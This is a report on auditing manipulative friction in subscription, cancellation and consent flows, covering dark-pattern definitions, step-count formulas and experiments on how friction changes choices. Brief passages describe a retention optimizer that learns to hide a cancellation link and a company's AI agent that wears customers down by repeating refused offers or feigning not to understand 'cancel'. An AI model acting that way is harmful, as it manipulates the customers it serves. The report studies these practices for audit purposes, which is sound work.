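# Detecting manipulative friction in interfaces and agents optimized by AI

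## Deciding what counts as manipulative friction

Manipulative friction is effort that a company puts between people and something they want to do, such as ending a subscription, claiming a refund or deleting their data. It benefits the company because some people give up or choose differently, and no legitimate purpose requires it. Designers, economists and regulators have studied the problem since about 2010, mostly under other names, and they developed their methods for finding it on screens that people had designed. Companies now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to write screens, choose among versions of them and talk to customers, and some customers use AI software to deal with companies for them.

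In an invented example, a woman wants to cancel a video subscription that took her two screens to start. Her account page has no cancellation link, and after some searching she finds one under "Manage benefits". The next page lists everything she will lose. Another offers her half price for three months, with a large coloured button to accept and a line of grey text to continue cancelling. The site asks for her password again, then tells her to phone an office that opens only on weekdays. She puts it off, and the company charges her for another month. *Explaining dark pattern* (Rijo, 2026) recounts a similar real case, in which the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that cancelling Amazon Prime took six clicks across four pages.

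The whole sequence, from her first attempt to the confirmation she never reached, is a flow. The half-price deal is a retention offer. The flow's interaction cost is the number of steps, inputs and prompts in it. That number alone would not show whether the company did anything wrong, because the password request, for example, may protect her from somebody who has picked up her phone.

### Dark patterns, sludge and obstruction

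"Dark pattern" is the oldest of the three terms in common use. Harry Brignull, a British user experience researcher, registered the site darkpatterns.org in July 2010 and published a library of twelve named techniques there. He adapted the term from "design pattern", which means a reusable solution to an interface problem. By 2023 he had switched to "deceptive patterns" because "dark" carried connotations he had not intended, but lawmakers had already adopted his first term. California's privacy law counts a user interface as a dark pattern if its design has the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing" people's autonomy, decision-making or choice. *What are Dark Patterns?*, by the law firm Koley Jessen, lists a dozen other states with broadly similar wording.

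Much of what the term "manipulative friction" covers is not friction. A false countdown clock hurries people, and a pre-ticked insurance box removes effort, since a customer who does nothing ends up with unwanted insurance.

The term "sludge" comes from behavioural economics. In 2008, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised "nudge" as a name for arranging choices to make the better option easier without forbidding the others. Thaler later called the misuse of such techniques sludge, and told Quartz that it has two defining characteristics, "friction and bad intentions". Sunstein's *Sludge Audits* leaves out intentions and defines sludge as "excessive or unjustified frictions", such as paperwork that takes people's time or money. Under this definition, a government office can produce sludge as easily as a company can.

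Thaler and Sunstein also disagree about scope. Newall (2022), in *What is sludge?*, points out that Thaler counted Bernie Madoff's investment fraud as sludge, though hardly anyone would call it a burden. Sunstein limits sludge to burdens but accepts that some of them help people. Shahab and Lades (2021), in *Sludge and transaction costs*, distinguish sludge, which makes good decisions harder, from dark nudges, which make bad decisions easier. For an audit, the most workable definition of sludge is friction that keeps people from outcomes that are good for them, whether or not anyone intended it.

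Under that usage, sludge and manipulative friction overlap but are not the same. A housing form that nobody has revised for twenty years may be severe sludge and yet benefit no one. If a gym hides the way to cancel from a member who wants to leave, the friction is manipulative even if staying would improve his health, because the choice was his.

Obstruction is the narrowest term and the closest to the subject here. Its fullest definition comes from Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, who merged ten academic and regulatory lists into one set of 64 types on three levels. High-level patterns are general strategies. Meso-level patterns are angles of attack, which an analyst can recognise in many kinds of product. Low-level patterns are particular means of execution on the screen, and these are the ones that software or a human reviewer is most likely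 to detect. Obstruction is a high-level strategy: it impedes the user's task, makes an interaction "more difficult than it inherently needs to be" and so dissuades the user from acting. Three meso-level patterns sit beneath it:

- Roach motel: people expect an action to be as easy to reverse as it was to take, and find a situation that is easy to enter and hard to leave. The low-level forms include accounts that nobody can delete and links that lead nowhere.
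- Creating barriers: people expect the interface to support their task, and find that it prevents or complicates the task. One low-level form stops shoppers from copying product details to compare prices.
- Adding steps: people expect a task to take only as many steps as the technology needs, and meet extra ones. The low-level form is the privacy maze, a control that users reach only through many pages with no overview.

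An auditor who looks only for obstruction will miss part of what held up the woman with the video subscription. The phone call and the surplus pages are obstruction, since one is a barrier and the others are added steps. But the unhelpfully named link is closer to what Gray and colleagues call hidden information, and the coloured button beside grey text is a false hierarchy. They classify both as interface interference. If the page of losses had tried to make her feel guilty, it would belong under social engineering. All of these take effort or attention and help the company keep her as a subscriber, so an auditor searching for manipulative friction has to look under more than one of the ontology's top-level headings.

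### Friction that protects

Many steps that slow people down are there for good reason. In *Seeing in the Dark*, Lewis and Vassileva compare two similar prompts. On GitLab, a service where programmers store code, a user who deletes a branch (a separate line of work on a project) must confirm first. The branch may be unrecoverable, and GitLab charges nothing for creating or deleting one, so it gains nothing from making the user hesitate. On the dating app Hinge, a user who tries to send an ordinary "like" sometimes sees a prompt suggesting a "rose" instead, a scarcer token that Hinge sells. Nobody would have lost anything by sending the like. Lewis and Vassileva therefore ask who stands to gain the resource at stake, which in the patterns they studied was money, data or attention, rather than going by the form of the step.

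Identity checks need the same treatment. Suppose a person asks a data broker, a firm that trades in personal information, for a copy of everything it holds on her. Without an identity check, a stranger could make the request in her name and receive her address. Now suppose she only asks the broker to stop selling her data. The broker releases nothing in response, so an impostor could at worst stop the sale of someone else's records. Demanding her passport for this request prevents very little harm, causes her a good deal of trouble, and gives the broker one more document. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law, draws a similar line. The definition of "verify" in its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) covers requests to see, correct or delete data, but does not mention requests to stop its sale.

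Delay is harder to judge because it can either protect users or obstruct them. A two-week wait before an account is erased lets people reverse a deletion they requested in anger or that a thief requested, without requiring any effort during the wait. In this respect it seems more defensible than a compulsory phone call, which takes up the customer's time during hours the company sets and may connect her to someone whose job is to keep her as a customer. But Gray and colleagues include "time-delayed account deletion" in their ontology as a kind of roach motel. To judge a particular delay, an auditor would have to check whether the company keeps charging during it and whether a single accidental login cancels the request without notice.

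Comparing the steps for leaving with the steps for joining provides useful evidence of manipulative friction, but it doesn't define it. A company that signs someone up in two screens has shown that it can build a short process. California applies this kind of comparison to privacy choices, where the path to the more protective option must not be longer, harder or slower than the path to the less protective one. But some actions should be harder than their opposites, as deleting a code branch should be harder than creating one. A company that adds an extra step therefore needs to show what harm the step prevents and why a lighter step would not prevent it.

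### The two-question test

Auditors need a procedure that gives the same answer when two people apply it to the same flow. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, developed one for the websites of data brokers registered in California, where residents have a legal right to see the data a broker holds about them. One annotator went through the request process at 100 brokers, stopping just before submitting, and recorded screens, notes and spoken comments. The annotators then answered two questions about each recording.

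The annotators first asked whether the flow violated a reasonable expectation of clarity and ease. They checked whether a person could find the way to make a request without excessive navigation, whether the instructions were consistent, whether each step seemed necessary, and whether buttons and links conveyed what they would do. They went on to ask how the flow impaired the request only if they found a violation. They chose the label based on that mechanism, so friction alone was not enough to justify one.

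In one of their examples, a privacy policy tells consumers to send requests "via email or webform" without giving an email address, and the only working route is a link labelled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". This flow immediately fails on expectation, and it receives more than one label because it does harm in more than one way. The promised email route is hidden information if the address appears elsewhere in the policy, and conflicting information if it does not. The misleading link is information without context if the page behind it explains that it also handles access requests, and feedforward ambiguity (an action whose result people cannot predict) if it does not.

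Two trained annotators independently judged 20 brokers, and Sun and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If p is the share of labels on which two people agree and c is the share expected by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.52 in the first round. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and judged 20 more brokers, and kappa rose to 0.74. If, for example, each annotator marked a pattern as present in 30% of cases, chance would produce 58% agreement, and the two kappas would correspond to raw agreement of roughly 80% and 89%.

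That level of agreement is respectable, and reaching it took shared definitions, full recordings and a round of discussion. Human labels used to score automated detectors are still inconsistent, especially in borderline cases such as identity checks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the ambiguity as part of what they are evaluating.

The term "reasonable expectation" is imprecise. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) offers a way to make it more precise by listing the standard functions of a familiar thing, such as a subscription, and then looking for products that omit some of them in a way that benefits the owner and harms the user. This also takes into account who benefits, which the two questions leave out. A clumsy form that harms the company as much as its customers can fail both questions and still not be manipulative.

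### Does anyone have to mean it?

Like Thaler, who refers to "bad intentions", other researchers include intent in their definitions. In *DECEPTICON*, a study of how dark patterns affect AI agents on the web, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) consider intent to deceive or manipulate central to the definition because it separates dark patterns from accidental poor design. Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research*, define manipulation as "an intentional algorithmic attempt to change a person's behavior". These definitions reflect a real worry that people who have only designed a bad form, which is common on the web, will face the serious charge of manipulation.

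Gray and colleagues, by contrast, count a design as a dark pattern regardless of what the designer intended. California mostly does the same. "Dark patterns aren't about intent, they're about effect," said Michael Macko of the state agency's enforcement division, quoted on Deceptive Patterns, the successor to Brignull's original site. *California Announces Dark Patterns as an Enforcement Priority*, by lawyers at Cozen O'Connor, describes how a company can create one by accident when a new law requires it to offer a privacy choice. The company adds the choice to an existing interface, and users cannot find it.

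Under California's regulations, a business's intent is a factor in deciding whether an interface is a dark pattern, but not a decisive one. If a business did not mean to impair choice but knows that its interface does so and leaves it alone, the interface may still be a dark pattern. In its 2024 draft, the CPPA proposed changing "may still be" to "is". Deliberate ignorance of the effect can also count against the business. This seems the better approach, partly because neglect usually favors the business. A company will quickly fix a broken sign-up page because the fault loses it money every hour, but a broken cancellation page can stay broken for a year without anyone deciding that it should.

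The dispute becomes pressing when no one set out to create the friction. Suppose a company uses an optimizer, software that chooses among versions of a page, to raise the share of customers who stay. The optimizer shows different versions to different customers, keeps the one with the lowest cancellation rate, and repeats. After some weeks, the winning version has the cancellation link where few people look. The designer who drew it did not mean to hide anything, and the manager asked only for better retention. This may not be a dark pattern under a strict intent test, but it is one under an effect test if the placement substantially impairs people's choice. Whether the company knew depends on what its staff saw in the results and what they chose not to look at.

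Under an effect test, the auditor doesn't need an internal email showing intent, but must show that the friction changes what people do and respond to any legitimate purpose the company offers for it.

### Four places where AI comes in

AI can enter a flow at several points, and each of them strains a different part of the definition.

When a company uses AI to write its interface, a developer might ask a language model for a cancellation page and publish the result. An auditor can record that page and apply the two questions to it, as with any other page. But the friction may not be intentional, since the developer may never have asked for a retention offer or a second confirmation screen.

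When AI tunes an interface, two customers may see different variants on the same day, and the variant chosen next month may not exist yet. Even a careful recording of one customer's session is therefore weak evidence of what other customers see.

When a company's AI agent deals with customers, there may be no screens to count. The agent can still impose effort by asking one more question, repeating an offer the customer has refused, or failing to understand the word "cancel". Gray and colleagues wrote their high-level strategies to apply across technologies, including voice interfaces, and Ruohonen and colleagues extend the idea of a dark pattern to software in general. California's definition uses the term "user interface", which describes a page of buttons better than a conversation.

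Finally, AI may act for the user. A user agent is software that browses or cancels on a person's behalf. A flow that would wear a person out, such as a long wait on hold, may take the user almost no effort when an agent handles it. Other obstacles may stop the agent altogether, such as a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and that test may be protecting the site from fraud. If the agent fails, the user still bears the loss and may not learn until the next bill that the subscription is still running.

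## Counting the effort a flow demands

Auditors and company lawyers will often disagree about whether a cancellation flow is laborious. Counting the effort it demands can narrow that dispute, provided that auditors decide beforehand where the flow begins and ends and what counts as a unit of effort.

### Recording the flow

In *Staying at the Roach Motel*, Sheil, Acar and colleagues (2023) published a protocol that other auditors can reuse. They bought and cancelled news subscriptions as invented customers, each with a separate browser profile and an internet connection that appeared to come from the right place. They recorded the screen throughout, always chose the shortest subscription term, and tried to submit every exit survey blank to see whether answers were required. When they had to cancel by phone, they noted how long the call lasted and what the company asked.

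*Redesigning Trust* (Awakan, Aroonwechkul and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest definitions of the units of effort. A step is a move from one screen to the next, however much there is to do on each screen. An input is a field the customer must fill in. A prompt is an interruption such as a warning, a confirmation box or a retention offer. A form with six required fields therefore adds one step and six inputs, while a discount offer on its own page adds one step and one prompt. Screens and fields that the customer can skip don't count.

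A company could try to lower its prompt count by packing a warning, a form and a document upload into one box. Awakan and colleagues count a box as a single prompt only if it poses one yes-or-no decision, stays within a word limit and asks for no data. They don't specify the limit, so auditors have to set it before they start.

Counting actions on a touchscreen requires finer rules. *Available but Not Usable* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how teenagers find safety settings on social media, counts a tap as a click only if the interface responds to it. Typing a letter doesn't count as a click, but going back does if it brings up a different page. The study records scrolls separately, counting each continuous swipe that moves the content as one scroll.

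Counting starts at the home screen of a signed-in customer, so it includes the steps needed to find the cancellation link. Otherwise, a company could get a low count by building a two-screen cancellation process and hiding the link to it.

Step counts capture waits and forced changes of channel less well. Awakan and colleagues code each as a separate step, which stops a company from hiding a phone call inside a single prompt. But a customer who opens her account page, has to call a number listed there and spends ten minutes on hold has then taken only three steps, the same number as someone who signs up in three screens. It seems better to record the minutes and the channel separately, and to treat a compulsory phone call as a finding in itself.

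The choice of stopping point can change the result even more. Awakan and colleagues count steps up to the first screen where the customer can request cancellation. The woman with the video subscription found a cancellation link on the second page she opened, so on a literal reading her flow has two steps, the same number as signing up. Her flow has six steps if the count continues through the page of losses, the half-price offer, the password request and the phone call. The same ambiguity affects Awakan and colleagues' own prototype, where the request screen comes at the second step but they count a third, which leads to the screen that confirms closure.

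German law allows at most one further step after a customer presses the cancel button, so its count begins about where Awakan and colleagues' rule would end. Sheil and colleagues found that only three of the eight German news sites they tested complied. An auditor can cover both parts of the process by counting steps until the company confirms the cancellation and marking the screen where a cancel option first appeared.

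### Comparing the way out with the way in

Once the counts exist, the obvious next move is to add them up. Awakan and colleagues define the interaction cost of a flow as

C = w_s S + w_i I + w_p P

where S, I and P are the numbers of steps, inputs and prompts, and the three weights, none of them negative, express how much effort each takes. A flow passes if leaving costs no more than joining. They offer this as a working meaning for "as simple as", the standard in a US cancellation rule that a court vacated in 2025.

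Nobody has established the weights. Awakan and colleagues illustrate the formula with invented counts for a subscription that is easy to start and hard to end, using weights of 1 for a step, 1.5 for an input and 2 for a prompt. The last column of the table shows the result if a prompt weighs 1 instead.

| Flow | Steps | Inputs | Prompts | Cost, prompt weight 2 | Cost, prompt weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
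| Sign-up | 3 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Cancellation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Redesigned cancellation | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

With the original weights, sign-up scores 3 + 6 + 2 = 11 and cancellation scores 6 + 0 + 6 = 12, so the flow fails. With the lighter prompt weight, the totals are 10 and 9, and the flow passes. The flow fails only when the prompt weight is above 1.5. A company's expert could defend a weight below that threshold as easily as a regulator's expert could defend one above it.

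Awakan and colleagues avoid the argument by comparing the components one at a time. They prove that leaving costs no more than joining under every possible weighting exactly when cancellation has no more steps, no more inputs and no more prompts than sign-up. The proof takes a few lines. Let ΔS, ΔI and ΔP be the numbers of steps, inputs and prompts at sign-up minus the numbers at cancellation. The cost of joining minus the cost of leaving is then

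w_s ΔS + w_i ΔI + w_p ΔP

If no component is larger at exit, all three differences are zero or more. The weights are also zero or more, so the sum is too. Now suppose one component, such as the number of steps, is larger at exit. If steps have a weight of 1 and the other components have a weight of 0, leaving takes more effort than joining. The same argument applies to inputs and prompts. In the example, cancelling takes six steps and three prompts, while joining takes three steps and one prompt, so cancellation fails regardless of the weight given to prompts.

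A pass under this test means that no choice of weights could make the counted effort of leaving exceed that of joining, while a fail means only that some choice could, and it may be an odd one. If the cancellation flow had four steps, no inputs and one prompt, it would fail by a single step, although leaving would take more effort than joining only if one step took more effort than filling in four fields. Such a result is a reason to ask the company what the extra step is for, but it doesn't show that the flow as a whole is harder.

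Comparison with sign-up also has a loophole, since a company could lengthen sign-up to justify a longer exit. Awakan and colleagues therefore add fixed limits on the steps and prompts at exit, independent of the company's sign-up flow. Their redesign allows three steps and one prompt. They give no behavioural evidence for those figures, and a regulator would have to defend its own. Some limit seems necessary even where nobody is gaming the test, because a bank with good reasons for a ten-screen credit card application could otherwise require ten screens to cancel.

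The number of inputs has no upper limit, on the reasoning that a company will be conspicuous if it demands data it already holds. That reasoning misses exit surveys, because their answers are new. Sheil and colleagues found that The Daily Wire, a US news site, made departing subscribers answer three questions and type the word "CONFIRM". Those four inputs are fewer than the six pieces of information the site asked for at sign-up. Awakan and colleagues allow no compulsory inputs at exit in their prototype, which would be the better general rule where the customer has already signed in.

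### Same count, different screen

Counting clicks would rate two of the sites that Sheil and colleagues tested as equal, because both took six clicks to cancel. At the Washington Post, the button to continue cancelling was the more prominent of the two on the page. At the Financial Times, however, one page had a yearly subscription already selected and a "Confirm change" button that would have moved the customer to the yearly plan. The button that cancelled was at the bottom of that page.

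Awakan and colleagues accept that their formula leaves out wording, visual emphasis and timing, and call it a minimum that a fair design must meet. They also require that the buttons for continuing and cancelling be equally prominent, with nothing preselected, and that the text state consequences without judging the customer's decision. An auditor can check button sizes fairly mechanically but must use judgement to decide whether a sentence is neutral, so some of the dispute that counting was meant to settle remains.

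A total also leaves out the order of prompts and how often they repeat. *Deception by Design* (2026) follows a hurried customer through twelve steps of a McDonald's ordering kiosk and labels the dark patterns on each screen and across successive screens. Pressure to add items recurs from the choice of meal onwards, and the last screens include more offers and a request for a donation. Refusing probably takes more effort the fifth time than the first, but the formula gives every prompt the same weight wherever it appears.

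### Click counts across countries

Most counts of real cancellation flows are simpler than the formula. Sheil and colleagues completed 67 subscriptions to 34 news sites in January and February 2023, as customers from Germany, the Netherlands, England, Texas and California. They counted clicks that led to the next page or task, but not those for creating an account or choosing survey answers. The table gives the averages for each customer on sites from their own country.

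| Customer | Clicks to subscribe | Clicks to cancel | Sites that required a phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.1 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 3.0 | 4.9 | 1 |
| England | 3.3 | 5.4 | 1 |
| Texas | 3.5 | 6.0 | 1 |
| California | 3.5 | 5.7 | 0 |

In every case, leaving took more clicks than joining, though usually only one to three more. Bloomberg had the largest gap, with three clicks to subscribe and ten to cancel. To cancel, the customer had to find a help article, start a chatbot, ask it to cancel, refuse a discount, confirm, and answer a compulsory survey.

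The averages leave out cancellations that required a phone call, since a call has no clicks to count. Three of the four calls in the study took about three minutes, and one took more than ten. Sheil and colleagues found most of the calls straightforward, and the phone number was often easier to find than a cancel button. But they were researchers working from a script, and they cite a 2017 survey in which people with mental health problems were three times more likely to avoid cancelling if they had to phone.

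Comparing how customers in different places cancel can reveal more than comparing cancelling with signing up. The Wall Street Journal let a customer in California cancel online in five clicks but required one in Texas to phone. Barron's, which has the same publisher and appears on the same settings page, let both cancel online, so the publisher evidently had a working online process that it did not offer the Texan for the Journal. California had a law requiring online cancellation for online subscriptions and Texas had none. That may explain the difference, although Sheil and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused the differences they found.

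These figures are from early 2023 and are out of date. Canceling a New York Times subscription online took seven clicks in the original test, but by December 2023 one of the researchers could no longer cancel online.

### The effort before the first choice

A click count also misses the work of finding something to click. Guo and Wei (2026), in *The Privacy Placebo*, measure that work on consent banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. Their script takes the shortest visible path to the first real alternative to accepting, such as a button to reject or customise, and stops once the visitor could use it. The index is

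PSI = α(D/vh) + βT + γF + δH

PSI stands for Performative Scrolling Index. D/vh is the distance scrolled, in screen heights, and T is the time in seconds. F is the number of times a keyboard user goes around a loop of controls without getting closer to a choice. H is the number of hidden controls the visitor has to reveal. The default weights are all 1.

In one of their illustrations, a banner hides the reject option behind a settings panel and scores 1.4 + 0.9 + 1 + 2 = 5.3. Putting the reject and customise buttons beside the accept button lowers the score to 0.9. A third version also adds an explanation and a permanent link for changing one's mind, but still scores 0.9 because the index measures only the effort before the choice.

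Guo and Wei ran the audit on 500 websites, in desktop and mobile layouts, with a pointer and with a keyboard alone. Of 2,000 attempts, 1,327 produced a usable record. The median score on desktop was 2.1 with a pointer and 2.7 with a keyboard; on mobile it was 2.8 and 3.5. People who cannot use a mouse may therefore face a harder flow than an auditor records with one, and the click counts above would not show the difference. The index also distinguishes designs with equal click counts. In their comparison, a banner that puts the refusal option below a long scroll and one that puts it in a collapsed panel both take two clicks, but the first scores 2.7 and the second 3.4.

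Adding screen heights to seconds looks arbitrary, and Guo and Wei treat the four separate measurements as the main result. They also recalculated the scores under 1,000 random weightings. Banners with refusal on the first screen had the lowest burden in 98.7% of the weightings, while folded panels scored worse than long scrolls in only 72.6%. Awakan and colleagues' proof explains why the second ranking is less stable. Long scrolls are worse on distance and folded panels are worse on hidden controls, so neither is worse on everything and their order must depend on the weights.

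As with the phone calls, the averages leave out some of the worst cases. In 58 attempts the banner loaded properly but the script failed to get through it, and Guo and Wei analysed those attempts separately. Auditors should publish any average alongside the number of flows that nobody could finish.

### The effort away from the screen

Sludge audits, which governments run on their own services, measure more of what a person has to do. The New South Wales (NSW) Behavioural Insights Unit, a team in an Australian state government, developed a widely used version from Sunstein's proposal. In *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’*, the unit describes an application that takes four hours of searching and reading, two calls to a help line and three forms of identification. On screen, that application might be a single short form, but the audit would include the four hours because one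 of its two main components is an assessment of time and cost.

Sixteen governments from 14 countries have tried such audits through a joint programme of NSW and the OECD. The OECD's *Fixing frictions*, which draws on ten of the resulting case studies, recommends a fixed step-by-step method and a standard tool for collecting data. Its definition of a sludge audit also covers psychological costs, which none of the counts above include.

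Sludge audits can also follow a process for longer. The NSW unit's *Reducing sludge in complaint-handling* (2026) covers finding out how to complain, case assignment, progress updates, the outcome and feedback afterwards. Refund audits also need to continue after the claim is accepted, because a company can accept it in two clicks and then ask for another document every fortnight.

These audits depend on cooperation, however. A government department can look up how long its own cases take, while an outsider auditing a company has to make a claim and wait. Awakan and colleagues also point out that the method has no threshold, so it can show that an application takes four hours but not how many hours would be acceptable.

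### Do the counts match what people experience?

Dong and colleagues give the most direct evidence on this because they measured the length of the same tasks twice. Two researchers first recorded the shortest route to six privacy and safety tasks on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube in November 2025. Eleven teenagers aged 14 to 17 then made 88 attempts at the tasks on platforms they regularly used. Separately from the length of each attempt, the researchers rated how much the teenager struggled, with "high" meaning the teenager got stuck, needed help or never finished.

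The length of the shortest route did not reliably predict difficulty. Setting a screen time limit took at least eight clicks on TikTok and four on YouTube, but one of seven teenagers struggled badly on TikTok, compared with two of four on YouTube. YouTube's relevant control was a reminder to take a break, and looking for the words "screen time" did not lead to it. Deleting an Instagram account was both long and hard. It took at least 13 clicks, and four of the six who tried it needed help.

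The number of clicks the teenagers actually made follows difficulty more closely. Across the attempts that Dong and colleagues list, the median is 6 clicks where they rated the struggle low and 15 where they rated it high. Part of that link is built in, because they treated extra clicks as one sign of struggle. The click counts for the two ratings also overlapped considerably. One teenager set a TikTok time limit in 22 clicks with little trouble, while another needed a hint to report a post on Instagram, which took only 4 clicks.

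The variation in click counts between people helps to show where the effort comes from. Deleting a TikTok account took everyone between 9 and 12 clicks, although the shortest route was five, so the extra effort was about the same for all of them. Reporting content on Snapchat could also be done in five clicks, but attempts took anywhere from 5 to 24, depending largely on whether the teenager knew how to bring up the menu.

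A low count can also mean that someone gave up or settled for less. Turning off every Instagram notification takes 83 clicks, and the teenagers averaged 4.6. They hadn't failed, since they were free to choose their own settings, but several kept the defaults or used a temporary pause. A flow that makes people abandon a cancellation after two screens will also produce very short recordings, so an auditor has to note whether the person got what they came for.

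These results can't establish general rates, because there were only eleven participants and each began a task wherever the previous task had left them. A randomised experiment points the same way as they do. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) assigned people to consent processes with different amounts of enforced reading and repetition, then asked them how burdensome the process had been. Heavier versions drew more complaints, but the association was modest, with a Cramér's V of about 0.22 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

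Counts of steps, inputs and prompts are therefore better evidence of what a company built than of how hard people find it to use. They are a sensible place to start because they take little effort and another auditor can repeat them. But before calling a flow difficult, an auditor should watch a few people try it for the first time and report how many finished without help.

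## Measuring what friction does to people's choices

A ten-click cancellation flow can stop almost nobody, even though one extra click elsewhere can stop most people who encounter it. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs to know what people would have done without the friction. Nobody can observe that for a single customer, but a randomized experiment can estimate it for a group. Each customer is randomly shown either the company's flow or a plain version that offers the same choice at the same price. The two groups should then differ only by chance and in the flow they saw, and statistical methods can estimate how large the chance differences are likely to be. If 90% of people finish cancelling in the plain version and 85% in the company's, the friction stopped about five people in every hundred.

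A comparison between versions has to count everyone assigned to each one, including people who close the page halfway through, because the friction may have affected them most. Companies routinely run such comparisons on their own customers, and the results can later become legal evidence. Outsiders usually have to build an imitation of the flow and recruit people to use it.

### An unwanted subscription, offered three ways

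The best-known experiments of this kind are by Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They surveyed a census-matched sample of American adults about privacy, then told them they had been enrolled in an identity-theft protection service that was free for six months and charged monthly after that. Participants thought their own money was at stake, but nobody was charged, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. The results cover 1,762 people, each of whom saw one of three versions.

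| Version | What people saw | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | One button to accept and one to decline | 11.3% |
| Mild | "Accept" preselected and recommended, no immediate way to decline, then a decline option worded as not wanting protection | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | The mild version, then screens about identity theft with enforced waits, and a confusing last question | 41.9% |

The mild version more than doubled acceptance, and the aggressive version multiplied it by 3.7. About 14 or 15 of every hundred people who saw the mild version accepted a service they would have declined on the plain page.

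People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. Only the aggressive version made people noticeably angrier. A company that wants to keep its reputation therefore has reason to prefer mild designs, and an auditor who looks for harm by counting complaints will tend to miss these designs.

In a second experiment, with nearly 4,000 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual techniques. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded language and claims about what other customers were doing had moderate effects, and messages urging people to act at once had no effect. Hidden information and trick questions need not add any steps, so the flow with the fewest steps may still mislead the most people.

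University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a later experiment by Strahilevitz and three other researchers that mostly extends the first study. More than 1,700 people made six privacy choices while signing up for an imitation streaming service. Some faced repeated requests to reconsider, less visible information, defaults that gave away more data, or extra clicks for the private option. These designs again changed what people chose, but they affected people at every level of education. The difference in susceptibility between education levels that Luguri and Strahilevitz found may therefore depend on the design or the kind of decision, and it would be unwise to assume that educated customers are safe.

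### One extra click on a consent banner

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited 563 Americans to install a browser extension that put its own consent banner on the real websites they visited and, where it could, passed their choices on to the site. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension picked one of six banner designs at random for each new site, so the researchers could compare the same person's choices under different designs.

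When all the options were visible and none was emphasised, people accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% in their own browsing. Moving "reject all" behind a settings button added about one click for people who wanted to refuse. This lowered the rejection rate by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites, from 24% to about 6%, and by 9.4 points in people's own browsing, from 14%.

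On the assigned sites, hiding the reject button raised the share of people who accepted cookies by 8.3 points and the share who closed the banner by 3.9 points. Most of the others who stopped rejecting chose cookie categories one by one. Measuring only acceptance would have missed more than half of the drop in rejections.

Colour and order mattered much less. Putting "accept all" first raised acceptance by 3.8 points in ordinary browsing, and also greying out the other buttons had no detectable further effect. At least for this kind of decision, an auditor with limited time should look for missing options before measuring button contrast.

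Farronato and colleagues also tested the opposite design, with "accept all" hidden and "reject all" in view. Acceptance in ordinary browsing fell by 43 percentage points, but most of those people closed the banner instead of rejecting cookies. On most American sites, closing the banner leaves tracking on. Friction changes choices whichever option is hidden, and we can't tell from the size of the change whether people got what they wanted.

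### Customers who stay because they do nothing

Experiments with imitation services last minutes, too short a time to follow an unwanted subscription that can last years. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses payment records to study the longer period. When a bank replaces an expired or stolen card, the customer usually has to give the subscription company new details. A customer who does nothing then loses the subscription instead of keeping it. If many customers leave in that month, some of them had probably been staying only because leaving required action.

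Researchers followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large American services, which they could not name. In ordinary months, the services lost an average of about 2% of their original subscribers. Around the time a subscriber's card was replaced, they lost about 8% a month for two months. One service lost more than 30% of its subscribers at that point.

To estimate how those departures affected revenue, Einav and colleagues modelled customers who reconsider a subscription only in some months and cancel if it is no longer worth the price. They estimated that customers had, on average, an 18% chance of reconsidering in a given month. Compared with customers who always paid attention, this inattention raised revenue by 87% on average, ranging from 14% to 230% across services. At the service with the largest effect, customers stayed 14.2 months instead of 3.9, and about 70% of revenue came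 from inertia.

A second model assumes that customers always pay attention but are put off by the effort of acting. It fits the data almost as well and puts the average revenue gain at 120%. The records don't establish which model is right, which matters for an audit because a customer who has forgotten a subscription needs a reminder, and a two-click exit would not help her. Einav and colleagues think forgetting is probably the larger cause. Their figures therefore include revenue from every kind of inertia, and only an unknown part of it comes from friction the company created.

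They also don't measure how friction affects who subscribes in the first place. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, studied 1.4 million readers who reached a European newspaper's paywall. Readers were randomly offered a trial that would either renew automatically or end by itself. Automatic renewal gave the newspaper more subscribers just after the trial, but fewer after a year. Readers offered automatic renewal were 35% less likely to take up any subscription during the promotion and 23% less likely to subscribe at all over 20 months.

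Miller and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the readers were inert, and that an inert subscriber who wanted to leave had an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel, close to the 82% implied by Einav and colleagues' attention estimate. If that chance stays the same every month, such a subscriber pays for an average of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, unwanted months. Subscribers who stayed on after an automatically renewing trial hardly used the site.

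Most inert readers seem to have anticipated their inertia (between 83% and 92%, according to the model). They protected themselves mainly by refusing the offer, so some of the harm fell on people who would have liked a subscription but never took one. An audit that starts with existing customers would miss these people.

Measuring only from existing customers onward can even reverse the result. Among people who took the trial and then stayed for at least a month as paying subscribers, conversion looked 1,200% higher under automatic renewal. That comparison leaves out readers who were put off by the offer and those who declined it but subscribed another way. The newspaper had fewer subscribers under automatic renewal when the count started from the offer.

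### What did people want?

Suppose a customer starts to cancel a subscription, sees an offer of half price for three months, and stays. She may have been worn down, or she may have wanted a lower price all along. The completion rate is the same in both cases, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by asking people beforehand what they want, asking whether they regret the result, or offering the choice again.

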